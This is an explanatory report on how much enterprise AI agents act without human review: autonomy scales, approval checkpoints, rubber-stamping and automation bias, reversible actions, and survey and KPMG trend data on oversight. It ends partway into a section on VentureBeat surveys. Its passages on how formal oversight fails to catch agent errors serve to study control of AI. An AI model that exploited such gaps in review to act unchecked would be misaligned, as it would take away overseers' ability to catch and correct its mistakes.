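# Human review and full autonomy in enterprise AI: how much runs unchecked, how that is changing, and whether it should

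## What do "human in the loop" and "fully autonomous" mean in a company's workflow?

Enterprise AI is the use of artificial intelligence in the day-to-day running of an organisation, for tasks such as answering customers, matching invoices to orders, sorting job applications and changing software. Human oversight means any arrangement in which a person checks, corrects or stops what the system does. It ranges from an employee approving every step to a company letting the software act and seeing only the monthly totals. The terms for arrangements between these extremes are common but have no settled meaning, and two companies that both report a "human in the loop" can mean very different amounts of checking.

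### Agents, chatbots and older automation

A workflow is a repeated business process with defined steps, such as handling a claim or releasing a software change. Long before language models, companies ran parts of their workflows on rules that people had written in advance. For example, a bank's system clears a card payment without an employee looking at it if the account holds the money and the details match. Payments that are unusually large or missing information go to a clerk.

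American health insurers settled 37% of claims automatically in 2002, 75% in 2009 and 79% in 2011, according to a survey by their association, America's Health Insurance Plans, reported in the trade magazine Managed Healthcare Executive. Fierce Healthcare's *Electronic claims offer faster receipt, processing* put the 2011 total at more than 453 million claims, and the cost of processing at 99 cents for an automatic claim and $3.99 for a pending one. That gap probably overstates the cost of human review, since the claims that get stuck are the more difficult ones. Decisions that no person reviews individually are therefore not new. They were tolerable because somebody had reviewed the rule behind them, which gives the same answer to the same input and which an auditor can read.

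A chatbot produces text, while an AI agent uses software tools to carry out a task in several steps, so it can change things outside the conversation. If a chatbot recommends a refund, an employee still has to issue it, but an agent with access to the payment system can send the money. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, sets four conditions for calling a product an agent. It must work with little oversight, break a broad goal into smaller steps, act on its surroundings through tools, and handle incomplete instructions. As a practical test, the survey required at least three tool calls without human help and write access to a computer.

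Thirteen of their 30 products are enterprise workflow agents, such as Microsoft Copilot Studio. The company typically lays out the steps of a process and lets the AI act within some of them, so fixed rules and an agent often share one workflow. The agent's part has no complete set of rules for an auditor to read, because the model chooses each step based on the case. The company learns how the agent behaves largely by reviewing cases, so who reviews them, and when, matters more for agents than it did for card payments.

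### One refund under four arrangements

Suppose a customer tells an online shop that a $140 coffee grinder arrived cracked, attaches a photo and asks for a refund. An AI agent reads the message, finds the order, checks the refund policy, sets the amount, instructs the payment system and replies to the customer. To describe the shop's oversight, we need to know who decides to issue the refund, when a person reviews the case (before the payment, after it, only for exceptions, or never), and what that person looks at.

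With a human in the loop, the payment takes effect only after a person approves it. A support worker opens the case, reads the complaint and the proposed amount, and can change anything before pressing a button to approve the payment. This step is a checkpoint, a point in the workflow at which someone can approve, change or stop what the AI proposes or has done.

How much protection a worker's approval gives depends on what the screen shows. If the worker approves each action separately, they see the order lookup, the payment and the letter as three requests, and can notice that the agent has opened the wrong customer's order. If they approve a plan ("check the photograph, refund in full, no return needed"), they do so before the agent has looked anything up. If they see only the finished output, they get an amount and a polite letter, which can both look correct even when the agent has used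 the wrong order.

With a human on the loop, the agent pays the customer immediately while a person monitors and can intervene. The supervisor sees the payment in a running list, with the order number, the amount ($140) and the reason ("damaged on arrival"). If the list looks odd, they can pause the agent. Pausing protects later cases but does little about a payment already made, which the company would have to recover from the customer or through the bank. A supervisor who reads the list the next morning is still loosely on the loop, but by then the agent may have repeated a mistake all night.

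Exception-based review sends a person only the cases that a rule, a threshold or the AI flags. The shop might hold every refund above $200 and any second claim from the same customer within a month. The grinder refund meets neither condition, so nobody reviews it. A refund for a $900 espresso machine would wait for a person, so the shop has a human in the loop for that case. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) distinguishes a pause at the same step in every case from what it calls escalation, in which the agent stops because its confidence is low or the inputs contradict each other. Escalation spares reviewers the easy cases, but it also leaves them dependent on the flag, so nobody would see a confident mistake about a $140 order.

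Under full autonomy, nobody at the shop routinely reviews individual refunds, either before or after the agent issues them. The shop may keep a complete log, and a manager may study the monthly total, but the customer is the first person to examine each refund. The customer will probably complain if the agent paid too little, but the shop may never discover an overpayment.

"Human in the loop" and "fully autonomous" describe steps in a workflow better than whole companies. A company can let its AI agent look up orders unsupervised, require a person to approve large payments, and have someone check a sample of letters each week. A manager there who answers a survey with "we keep a human in the loop" may mean either the approvals or the weekly checks.

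### The five-level scale

Researchers have tried to replace such labels with graded scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and metrics, lists three ways to grade autonomy: by the agent's performance, the agent's role, or the user's role. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades it by the user's role. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without the user's involvement, and it names five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The paper illustrates them with an agent that researches the economic impact of generative AI. The same scale applies to the refund as follows:

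| Level and user's role | How the shop handles the refund | What the worker sees | What the worker can still undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The worker runs the case and calls on the agent to find the order or summarise the policy | Every step, because the worker takes it | Everything up to the payment |
| 2. Collaborator | The worker judges the photograph while the agent checks the order and drafts the letter | A shared case file that both edit | Any of the agent's work; the worker can take over at any time |
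| 3. Consultant | The agent leads and asks, for instance, whether the shop wants the grinder back | The plan, and the agent's questions | The worker can pause the agent and request changes, but may be unable to edit directly |
| 4. Approver | The agent completes the case and stops for a signature on the payment | A finished proposal | Everything up to the signature |
| 5. Observer | The agent pays and writes to the customer | An activity log | Nothing in this case; the worker can only switch the agent off |

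Feng and colleagues' main claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. The model, tools and request are the same at every level in the table. A company can run a very capable agent at level 1, or a weak one at level 5 if the task is simple enough. It can also change the level without changing the agent. For example, many products have an auto-approve setting that lets the agent act without asking permission each time. When it is on, no one approves the actions it covers beforehand.

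"Human in the loop" is looser than the scale's terms. It can describe any of the first four levels, since agents at all of them are supposed to stop for approval before consequential actions. Oversight also varies within level 4, because the user may specify in advance which actions need approval. If the shop lists every payment, a person decides on every refund, but if it lists only payments above $200, level 4 becomes exception-based review and the grinder refund goes through without anyone checking it.

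Definitions differ even more at the top of the scale, level 5. For Feng and colleagues, the person at this level is an observer who can only read logs and press an emergency off-switch. Safin and Balta, who adapted the scale for regulated settings, let the person intervene, and give the example of a supervisor who reviews flagged exceptions. *Defining AI Agents* states, citing earlier work, that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, yet Safin and Balta place a public-sector document-sorting system at level 5 whenever its confidence is high. A count of fully autonomous systems therefore depends on whether the term means that nobody can intervene or only that nobody routinely does. The second definition suits a company's workflow better, since someone could, in principle, shut down almost any business system.

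Others have adopted the scale nonetheless. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses it in a scheme for grading the risk of agents that companies build in-house. Staufer and colleagues use it in their index of commercial products, though Feng co-wrote both the index and the scale.

Grading automation is a much older idea. The TrustX framework traces it to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for the remote control of undersea vehicles, and from there to *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019), a report for the American research organisation MITRE, reproduces the ten levels from the 2000 paper. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time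 to veto before it goes ahead. At level 7 it acts and then informs the human, at level 8 it informs the human only if asked, and at level 9 it does so only if it decides to. At level 10 it ignores the human.

With those middle steps, the shop could hold the refund until someone approves it, send it after thirty minutes unless someone cancels it, or send it at once and notify the worker. Feng's scale has no separate level for the second or third option. Parasuraman and colleagues also divided the work into four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, carrying it out) and proposed that designers can automate each to a different degree. The shop could have the agent do all the reading and checking while an employee decides the amount.

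### Approval without control, and control without approval

These scales all describe how a workflow is meant to run. Formal oversight exists when the workflow gives a person the right and the opportunity to approve, change or stop an action. Oversight is effective when it stops wrong actions or corrects them before they do harm. One measure of effectiveness is the catch rate, the share of wrong or harmful actions that a reviewer stops. Two cases show how much formal and effective oversight can differ.

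Suppose the support worker receives 300 refund proposals a day and approves each within two seconds without reading it. The shop officially has a human in the loop, at level 4. If six proposals are wrong, all six go out, and the catch rate is zero. Customers get the same decisions as under full autonomy, somewhat later, and an employee's name appears in the log beside every mistake. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open problems of level 4, and they concede that level 4 and level 5 agents carry similar risks when a simple approval is the only difference between them.

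Two mechanisms can produce this behaviour in conscientious people. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, and approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests accumulate. Parasuraman and colleagues warned in 2000 that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". At the refund desk, for example, workers who used to decide cases now watch the agent decide them. Only observation can show how often reviewers stop reading. Even an attentive worker can't tell that the agent picked the wrong order if the screen shows only an amount and two buttons.

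A company can also replace the human approver with an automated reviewer, a second AI system that allows or blocks the agent's proposed actions. This reviewer may catch more or fewer errors than a tired employee. Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever issues the request, "human or AI", so the workflow may still count as level 4 on their scale even though no person takes part in it. The level number alone therefore doesn't show whether a person is involved.

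The opposite case is an agent that needs nobody's approval but can take only reversible actions. Autonomy is separate from what Feng and colleagues call agency, the capacity to carry out intended actions, which depends on the agent's tools. An agent that runs calculations all day unsupervised has high autonomy but little agency. Safin and Balta grade agency on their own five-level scale. The fourth level covers changes that are easy to undo, such as drafts and pending records, and the fifth covers changes that are hard to undo, such as payments. They point out that whether a person must approve an action has no bearing on whether anyone can reverse it. They argue that the more freely an agent runs, the less it should be able to do, because people have fewer chances to correct it. They say this design argument still needs empirical testing.

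For the grinder, the shop could let the agent create only a pending refund. Safin and Balta call this write staging. The agent writes to a draft layer, and the draft can be discarded without changing the official record. No one has approved the agent's action, so that step lacks oversight by the formal test, but an employee can still cancel a mistaken refund before it takes effect.

Whether people stay in control then depends on what turns the draft into a payment. If an employee releases it, the human check just happens one step later, and the employee can still approve it without checking. If a timer releases it at six o'clock, the shop has the veto window of the older scale, and any mistake nobody spots by six becomes a payment. Reversible actions keep people in control only if someone notices the error while it is still easy to undo.

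The document-sorting system that Safin and Balta describe shows how hard it can be to say which actions are reversible. It reads incoming letters, emails and receipts, assigns each to a department and forwards it by email. Its designers first considered having an expert confirm every dispatch, but as accuracy improved, they kept review in the working system only for low-confidence items. Safin and Balta give no error rate for either version. They class the emails as reversible because recipients can correct a misdirected item. But the email can't be unsent, and if the letter holds personal data, the wrong department has already read it by the time anyone corrects the mistake. In the high-confidence cases, any error correction was left to the recipients, whom the workflow had never asked to approve anything.

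## How much enterprise AI runs without human review today?

Nobody has counted the AI decisions that companies leave unreviewed. Estimates come mostly from surveys of managers, and those from mid-2025 to late 2026 range from 6% to 59%. Much of the spread comes from differences in the questions. Most results were below 20% when researchers asked about full autonomy or about whole processes that run without approval. The results above 50% also include AI that acts alone only within rules the company has set.

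### The surveys side by side

The newest and highest figures come from Avanade, a technology consultancy that hired the research firm Vanson Bourne to survey 3,600 business decision-makers in August and September 2026. The respondents came from 11 markets, according to *79 percent of APAC firms say AI spending is too incremental* (Gadgets Magazine, 2026). *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Help Net Security) reports the results for five types of AI, and *Indian companies trust AI with greater autonomy* (The Tribune) reports separate answers for generative AI.

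Box, which sells document management software, had The Harris Poll survey 1,640 IT decision-makers and published a summary as *Agentic AI is here* (2026). G2, a business software review site, interviewed 303 professionals for *Bounded Autonomy*. The analyst firm HFS Research worked with the technology company Altimetrik to survey 505 senior executives for *Humans at the Helm of AI*, and with the services company Genpact (2026) to survey another 545.

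Two surveys are a year older. One, by the research and advisory company Gartner (2025), covered 360 IT application leaders. The other, by Harvard Business Review Analytic Services, covered 603 business and technology leaders, and Lichtenberg (2025) summarised its results for Fortune in *HBR: Only 6% of companies fully trust AI agents*.

| Survey and date | Who answered | Sponsor | What the figure counts | Result |
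|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avanade, August–September 2026, as reported by Help Net Security | 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with revenue above $500 million | Avanade | The AI their teams use can "act within defined rules without routine review", or else can "finish whole processes with no human approval" | 54% (generative tools) to 59% (chatbots and virtual agents) |
| Box, 30 April–8 May 2026 | 1,640 IT managers at companies with 100 or more employees in the US, UK, France and Japan | Box | The organisation runs AI agents "autonomously at scale" | 19% |
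| G2, 2026 | 303 professionals, in interviews of 4 to 32 minutes | G2 | AI may assist with sensitive work, but a person must approve | 77% |
| HFS Research, 2026 | 505 senior executives at Global 2000 companies | HFS and Altimetrik | "AI operates with high autonomy in critical workflows" | 7% |
| Genpact, published April 2026 | 545 senior executives in 11 industries | Genpact and HFS | Agents run in supervised modes, "with humans retaining final approval over most actions" | Nearly 80% |
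| Gartner, May–June 2025 | 360 IT application leaders at organisations with 250 or more employees | Gartner | "Considering, piloting, or deploying" agents that "do not require human oversight" | 15% |
| Harvard Business Review Analytic Services, July 2025, as reported by Lichtenberg | 603 business and technology leaders worldwide | Workato and Amazon Web Services | The company fully trusts agents to run core business processes autonomously | 6% |

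The wording in the table comes from publishers' summaries and press reports, and may differ from the questionnaires. The G2 and Genpact rows measure supervision, so a higher number in those rows means less autonomy.

### Where each survey draws the line

Avanade's range of 54% to 59% combines managers whose AI acts within defined rules without routine review and managers whose AI completes whole processes without approval. These arrangements are quite different, because in the first a person may still decide flagged cases.

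In Avanade's survey, 19% of respondents across all markets said that generative AI completes defined processes from beginning to end without routine human approval, and 29% said their organisations require explicit approval before it acts, according to The Tribune. Help Net Security gives 54% for the beginning-to-end answer and the answer about defined rules combined. If both outlets drew on the same question, about 35% chose the answer about defined rules, and about 17% gave some other answer. The beginning-to-end answer would then make up roughly a third of the combined figure. Even the 19% may include companies that check a sample afterwards, since "without routine human approval" is weaker than "no human approval".

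National averages differ too. In India, 28% reported end-to-end operation without routine approval, and 24% reported a requirement for explicit approval.

The results for the five technologies are close. Robotic process automation (software that moves data between programs by following steps written in advance), predictive analytics and natural language processing each scored 56%, and generative tools scored 54%. We might expect a wider gap, because robotic process automation follows rules that a company can read in advance and generative tools don't. A predictive model that only forecasts sales may also have no action for anyone to approve. The managers may have given the same general impression of their team's AI for all five technologies, though companies may also supervise all five in similar ways. Either way, a good part of what Avanade counted is the kind of automation that ran without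 review long before agents existed.

HFS Research published results for every level of its scale, which show how much the share of executives counted as using autonomous AI depends on the cut-off. Of the 505 executives surveyed, 23% said they use AI mostly for insights or recommendations, and 31% said it automates defined tasks with human oversight. Another 19% described multi-step workflows in which people and systems share control, 20% described partial autonomy in select processes, and 7% described high autonomy in critical workflows. Counting only high autonomy gives 7%, including partial autonomy gives 27%, and including shared control as well gives 46%.

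### One retailer's answers

Suppose a retailer has annual revenue of $900 million and handles 20,000 refunds a month. Its AI agent pays claims up to $200 without review and holds larger ones for an employee, while a supervisor monitors the running list. An agent also prepares supplier payments, and a finance manager approves each one. The retailer has no plans to change either process.

If Vanson Bourne calls the retailer's head of customer service, she says her team's AI acts within defined rules without routine review, and the retailer counts toward Avanade's majority. If Gartner calls the head of IT, he says the company isn't considering agents that need no human oversight, because the supervisor watches the refunds and the finance manager approves the supplier payments, so the retailer isn't counted in Gartner's 15%.

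The retailer would also fall outside the 6% of Harvard Business Review respondents who fully trust agents with core processes. It would most likely say it trusts them with limited or routine tasks, as 43% of respondents did. In an interview with G2, the finance manager would say that sensitive work needs a person's approval, which would put the retailer among G2's 77%.

Other questions have no clear answer. Thousands of automatic refunds a month could count as running agents "autonomously at scale", but a respondent might also reserve that phrase for companies that use agents in every department. It is also unclear whether people at the retailer keep "final approval over most actions", as in the Genpact survey. They don't if "most" refers to the number of actions, since most refunds are issued without human approval, but they probably do if it refers to the amount of money.

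All of these answers are true of the same two agents, so an analyst could cite the retailer as evidence either that companies have given up control of their AI or that they have kept it.

### Trust, plans and practice

The surveys also cover different stages of letting AI act. Harvard Business Review Analytic Services asked about trust. A company can trust an agent but still keep approvals because a regulator or customer wants them. It can also let an agent run unsupervised on minor work without trusting it with anything important. Lichtenberg reports that 39% of respondents in the same survey restricted agents to supervised uses or noncore processes. Some of those noncore processes may well run without review, but the 6% figure excludes them all.

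Gartner's 15% includes companies that were only considering fully autonomous agents, so the share running them in mid-2025 must have been 15% or less. Avanade asked what a team's AI can do, which is a question about permission, and an agent with permission to finish a process may rarely do so. Box asked what organisations run, which is closest to practice, but respondents could interpret "autonomously" and "at scale" differently.

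Box's figures for autonomous agents appear to have fallen by more than half between 2025 and 2026, but differences in the questions and samples are a much more likely explanation than a real decline. *Box survey shows early adopters of AI agents are flourishing*, an article that appears to cover the company's 2025 survey, put use of agents at 87% of organisations, "including 41% for fully autonomous operations". In 2026 Box reported that 19% were running agents autonomously at scale. A real decline would be surprising because, according to Box, the share of organisations calling themselves advanced or leading-edge rose from 8% to 64% over the same year. Box calls comparisons with its 2025 survey "directional at best", because that survey covered other countries and selected respondents differently.

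The surveys also use different denominators. *The maturity gap* (2026), another chapter of Box's report, states that 99% of organisations use AI in some form, 83% run agents, 42% have built agents into complex workflows across teams, and 19% run them autonomously at scale. That last group makes up about 23% of the organisations that run agents. The share of all organisations and the share of those with agents would be further apart in a survey where fewer companies had agents.

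Estimates of how common agents are also depend on the question asked. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents. Scaling agents is a stricter test than running one somewhere in the organisation, which may explain much of the gap with Box's 83%. In mid-2025, 75% of Gartner's respondents said they were piloting or deploying some form of agent, or had already deployed one. That same summer, only 9% of the Harvard Business Review respondents said they had fully deployed agentic AI, and half said they were piloting or exploring it.

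A percentage of respondents is also easy to misread as a percentage of work. G2's summary says human approval is required "in 77% of cases", but the body of the report shows that 77% is a share of the people interviewed. At their companies, sensitive decisions may make up half of what the AI does, or a hundredth. Similarly, 54% of Avanade's respondents doesn't mean 54% of companies, because each manager spoke for a team, and a large company can have many teams with different rules.

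### What the respondents know

Surveys of this kind depend on managers knowing what their systems do. *Control* (2026), the governance chapter of Box's report, found that 39% of organisations have comprehensive visibility of sanctioned and unsanctioned AI use. The share was 73% among organisations that call themselves leading-edge and 17% among early-stage ones. The respondents are IT managers with a say in AI decisions, so they should know more than most. If most of them can't see all the AI in use, their estimates of how much runs autonomously are partly guesses.

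Support for letting AI act alone seems to vary with seniority. Help Net Security's *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (2026) describes a survey in which 77% said their organisation hesitates to let AI make an operational decision without human approval. Technical specialists, who deploy and run the systems, favoured supervision more than business and IT leaders did, and fewer of them expected autonomous IT to become the company's operating model. They also rated their organisation's data lower. A poll of executives could therefore make companies look more ready for autonomous AI than a poll of engineers at the same companies would.

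The Avanade survey contains some direct evidence of exaggeration. Veja's *Sua empresa é tão avançada em IA quanto diz?*, a Brazilian magazine article on the survey, reports that 79.6% of the 230 Brazilian respondents thought their company presents itself publicly as more mature in AI than it is. They were describing their company's marketing, and may have answered the survey frankly themselves. Still, a respondent who wants the company to look modern has a reason to describe its AI as more independent than it is.

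Surveys could just as plausibly undercount unreviewed AI work, because they mostly measure autonomy that a company has authorised and leave out cases where employees simply don't check the output. In the same Avanade survey, Help Net Security reports, 45% of respondents believed their people use AI output without checking its accuracy or suitability, and 31% reported unapproved tools in use. If an employee pastes an AI-written contract clause into an email without reading it, the company's official workflow may still show a human author, and a manager asked about autonomous AI would probably not think to count it.

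G2's interviews avoid some of these problems because people could describe their arrangements without choosing from a list. Of those interviewed, 54% described exception-based review, 39% said a person reviews every output or step, and the remaining 7% relied on checkpoints for higher-stakes decisions. But G2 used AI to sort the 303 transcripts into categories, with review by its research team, and the totals differ within the report. A second count of oversight arrangements puts review of every output at 36% and "minimal routine review," with a person as fallback, at 13%.

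G2's 42% figure is best not used, because G2 gives it two meanings that are close to opposite. In its advice to software sellers, G2 writes that only 42% let agents run core workflows unsupervised. In its section on timelines, it reports that 42% said autonomous agents were still multiple years away from core workflows. The unsupervised version looks like a mistake, because the timeline version comes with a detailed breakdown and fits the rest of the report, in which only 8% favoured fully agentic operation.

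Commercial interest is harder to correct for, because a high figure can help a company that sells controls and a low one can help a company that sells whatever is said to be missing. Avanade sells help with adopting and controlling AI, and its survey found that autonomy was widespread and that 87% of respondents wanted better ways to approve, monitor and control AI. Workato sells an automation platform, and the report it sponsored found low trust in agents and presented "enterprise orchestration", which connects a company's systems and data so that agents can use them, as a way to prepare. These interests don't make the figures false, but they give sponsors a reason to choose the most striking wording for a headline.

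### Two studies of agents themselves

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by studying particular systems. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) is a study of how agents work, based on interviews and a survey of the people who build them. The researchers interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025, each about one system in production or in a pilot with real users, and received 306 survey responses from practitioners. Their main results use only the 86 survey responses about systems in production or pilots.

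Their best-known finding is that 68% of deployed agents run fewer than ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% run fewer than five. Every survey question was optional, and only 60 people answered this one, so the 68% represents about 41 systems. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, but this sample was not random. The researchers recruited through events on AI agents, an online course at Berkeley and professional networks. They describe their results as evidence of how practitioners approach deployment "rather than as fixed prevalence estimates".

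In interviews, the builders told Pan and colleagues that they deliberately limit the agents' autonomy, including by keeping runs short, because they can't yet make the agents reliable enough without such limits. In 16 of the 20 cases, the team had defined the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. It has some freedom within each task but can't change the order or the goal. Another agent investigates software failures and writes reports for engineers but can't modify the live system. Only one team allowed unconstrained exploration, and it kept the agent in a closed test environment and ran rigorous automated checks on its output.

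Even a short run can take effect before a person checks the result. The refund agent in the previous section handled the case in six steps and had sent the money by the fifth. If the customer then writes back, a builder might count that message as user intervention. A predefined workflow limits what the agent can do, but a company can still run one all day without anyone looking at individual cases, as banks do with card payments.

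Other parts of the study give better evidence of checking. Among the 31 people who answered a question about evaluation methods, 74% said that experts, operators or users validate the agent's output. In the interviews, Pan and colleagues found that the agent often suggests an action and an expert gives final approval. Some teams used a second model to grade responses, and all of them combined it with human review. Some of these teams sent low-confidence cases to experts and checked a random sample of the high-confidence ones. Many outputs then reach users without anyone having seen them, even though the builder can truthfully say that humans evaluate the system.

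The AI Agent Index, by contrast, seems to show more autonomy. Staufer and colleagues place many deployed enterprise agents at levels 3 to 5 of the five-level scale, where the user is a consultant, an approver or only an observer. They relied on public material such as documentation, websites and demonstrations, and did not test how the products behave. For platforms on which customers build their own agents, they rated the most capable version a customer could readily configure. They also excluded the least autonomous products, those below level 2. They asked the 30 developers to correct the entries, but only 4 sent substantive comments.

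These findings are compatible. The index describes what companies can buy, while Pan and colleagues describe what builders say they have put into use. A cautious customer could set a product that can run at level 5 to stop after every fourth step. A level 4 agent that completes six steps and then waits for approval would also fit both findings.

The two studies also cover mostly different systems. Staufer and colleagues excluded internal company systems and agents made for a single field. Of the 20 cases that Pan and colleagues studied, 17 were custom in-house implementations, and many served a specific field such as insurance or chemistry. Neither study examined how the thousands of companies that buy an off-the-shelf enterprise agent set it up. If most buyers keep the cautious settings, few of them use the autonomy described by levels 3 to 5.

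I put more weight on Pan and colleagues as evidence of practice in 2025, because they spoke to people who knew how their systems ran. But their fieldwork ended in November 2025, and a ten-step limit that made sense for that year's models may already seem strict.

### The share that nobody has measured

None of these surveys or studies gives the share of all AI decisions that no person reviews, weighted by how much the decisions matter. To calculate it, a researcher would need a record of every AI decision at a representative set of companies, showing whether anyone reviewed it before or after it took effect, and some measure of how much harm a mistake could do.

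The share of decisions made without review can be very different from the share of money those decisions move. Suppose that 19,000 of the retailer's 20,000 monthly refunds fall below the $200 limit and average $40, while the other 1,000 average $600. The company also makes 500 supplier payments averaging $20,000. The agent handles 19,000 of the 20,500 decisions without review, or 93%. But those refunds total $760,000 out of about $11.4 million, so only 7% of the money moves unreviewed. If the agent also paid suppliers without review, its share of decisions would rise by about two percentage points, but its share of the money would rise from 7% to 95%.

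The existing studies can't detect a change like that. Pan and colleagues count each system once, although 43% of the deployed systems serve hundreds of users and 26% serve from tens of thousands to more than a million a day. The surveys count each respondent once, whatever the size of the company. The closest figure to a share of work comes from the IT survey that Help Net Security described, in which companies had automated 19% of their IT operations. But automation can include human approval, and the figure could give restarting a printer the same weight as shutting down a payment system.

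Money is a crude measure of consequence. When an AI system rejects a job applicant, the company pays nothing at that moment, and the applicant may never learn that no person read the application. A wrong refund of $140 costs the shop $140, but the harm from a wrong answer about a medicine could far exceed the medicine's price. Any figure weighted by consequence would depend on someone's judgement of how such harms compare, so two careful researchers with the same complete logs could report different shares.

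## Is full autonomy growing?

Large companies run many more AI agents than they did in early 2025, so the number of unreviewed actions may well have risen. That doesn't mean more companies let agents act without review. Where researchers have repeated a question about human checks, most of the answers have moved towards more checking.

Measuring a trend requires asking similar people the same question on at least two dates, and most of the surveys in the previous section cover only one date. Three series come closer: KPMG's quarterly survey of large American companies, two monthly surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat, and two surveys of product officers by PYMNTS, a news and research company that covers payments. None is known to have surveyed the same companies each time, so any change may partly reflect differences in who answered.

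### KPMG's series, one answer at a time

KPMG, an accounting and advisory firm, surveys executives at US companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion. In the first quarter of 2025, KPMG (2025) asked 130 of them which measures their organisation was putting in place over the next 6 to 12 months to limit the risks of AI agents, so the answers describe plans as well as current practice. The four shares it published for the third quarter of 2025 add up to 240%, so respondents could evidently pick several answers.

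KPMG's quarterly reports include only some of the answers, and the selection changes each quarter. Two of the answers mention a human in the loop but describe different arrangements, so their figures don't form a single trend. A dash in the table means the reports give no figure for that answer.

| Quarter | Not comfortable with autonomous agents, will require a human in the loop | No access to sensitive data without human oversight | A person validates outputs but not each action | High-risk cases in which agents may not decide | Companies deploying agents |
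|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 28% | 52% | – | – | 11% |
| Q2 2025 | 45% | 45% | 25% | – | 33% |
| Q3 2025 | 61% | 63% | 42% | – | 42% |
| Q4 2025 | – | 60% | – | – | 26% |
| Q1 2026 | – | – | 57% | 44% | 55% |
| Q2 2026 | – | – | 52% | – | 53% |
| Q3 2026 | – | – | – | 49% | 62% |

In KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2025), the share of organisations that said they were still uneasy about autonomous agents and would insist on a human in the loop rose from 28% to 45% in the second quarter of 2025, then to 61% in the third. If each quarter had 130 respondents, chance alone could produce a difference of about 12 points between two quarters, so the latest rise of 16 points is probably more than noise.

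However, the other three answers published for both quarters rose by almost the same amount. Limits on sensitive data gained 18 points, validation of outputs gained 17, and a preference for agents from trusted technology providers gained 19. If unease about autonomy explained the results, we would expect it to have risen faster than the preference for trusted providers. Companies may have tightened all their requirements at once as they moved from pilots to deployment, or the third-quarter respondents may have selected more answers.

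KPMG's *AI at Scale* (2026), the press release for the fourth quarter, mentions that nearly half of companies used human-in-the-loop controls across high-risk workflows. That wording matches neither of the earlier answers, so the figure doesn't belong in either column. The finding that discomfort rose therefore covers only the first nine months of 2025. Discomfort may have kept rising after that, or fallen once companies had used agents for a year.

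The validation answer, that "a human validates outputs but does not oversee each agentic action or decision", has a longer record. KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026) reports that the share giving this answer rose from 25% in the second quarter of 2025 to 57% in the first quarter of 2026. Some accounts put the share at 22% in the first quarter of 2025, but KPMG's own report for that quarter gives no figure for it. In the second quarter of 2026, the share was 52% among the 204 leaders KPMG surveyed. A five-point fall between samples of that size could easily be due to chance, so the share has probably levelled off.

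A rise in this answer could mean more oversight or less. A company that used to check nothing would push the figure up by having someone read the agent's letters. So would a company whose staff used to approve the order lookup, the refund and the letter separately and now see only the finished letter, even though it has removed two checks. Cybersecurity Dive reported that nearly 60% of businesses in the first-quarter survey planned to have employees validate each of the agents' outputs. It left out the second half of the answer's wording, and this omission makes the result look more cautious than it is.

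The answer about high-risk cases is clearer, but KPMG has published it only twice. Its report for the first quarter of 2026 gives 44% on a line that also mentions trusted providers, while Cybersecurity Dive gives 43% for bans on autonomous decisions alone. For the third quarter, KPMG reported that 49% have defined high-risk scenarios in which AI may not decide autonomously. With samples of about 200, a rise of five or six points could easily be due to chance.

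A company with such a ban may also allow full autonomy elsewhere. A bank that forbids its agent to refuse a mortgage, for example, may let it answer routine account queries without review. The other half of the companies are just as hard to classify, because a company with no list of forbidden cases might trust its agents with everything or have no autonomous agents at all.

### Breaks in the KPMG series

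The deployment figure falls from 42% to 26% in the last quarter of 2025, then more than doubles in the next. Large companies are unlikely to have withdrawn that many agents and reinstated them within six months. KPMG attributed the dip to leaders adopting "more sophisticated definitions of what constitutes a true agent", and said its own clients were moving ahead. If so, the change in definition may have affected the other columns too. An executive who no longer counts a chatbot as an agent may answer questions about agents differently even if nothing at the company has changed.

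The sample is another problem. The fourth-quarter release describes a survey of 130 leaders, but its data tables add up to 305. The percentages in those tables closely match the averages of three industry surveys that KPMG (2026) published a month later, covering banking, technology and media, and asset management. For instance, the tables show 23% expecting agents to create new specialist roles, which is the average of the 21%, 33% and 15% reported for the three industries. So the tables probably describe those industries and not large companies in general.

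This matters for one result that seems to bear directly on autonomy. KPMG reported that in the third quarter of 2025, 76% of leaders expected humans to manage and direct agents over the next two to three years. That figure fell to 27% in the fourth quarter and rose to 57% in the following quarter. A change in who answered is a much simpler explanation for at least part of the swing than leaders changing their minds twice in two quarters.

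The overall growth in deployment, from 11% to 62%, is too large to dismiss in the same way, although KPMG describes the 62% in one place as companies deploying agents and in another as companies "building, testing, or deploying" them. The narrower meaning is more likely, because KPMG compares the 62% with a 53% figure that excludes the 35% of companies that were still running pilots.

Other repeated surveys also show deployment growing. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) found that 40% of large companies were scaling agents in 2026, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller companies the share stayed at 22%. KPMG's *Global AI Pulse* (2026), which covers 20 countries and had more than 2,100 respondents in each wave, found that the share of organisations embedding AI across their operations rose from 13% to 22% between the first and second quarters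 of 2026. The growth of deployment, at least in large companies, is better established than any trend in oversight.

### VentureBeat's July and August surveys

In July and again in August 2026, VentureBeat asked a narrower question about agents that change software: whether companies let automated evaluations alone decide if a production change goes live. A production change is a change to the live system that customers or employees use, and automated evaluations are tests that score the agent's work without a person reading it. Plumb (2026) reports the results in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*.

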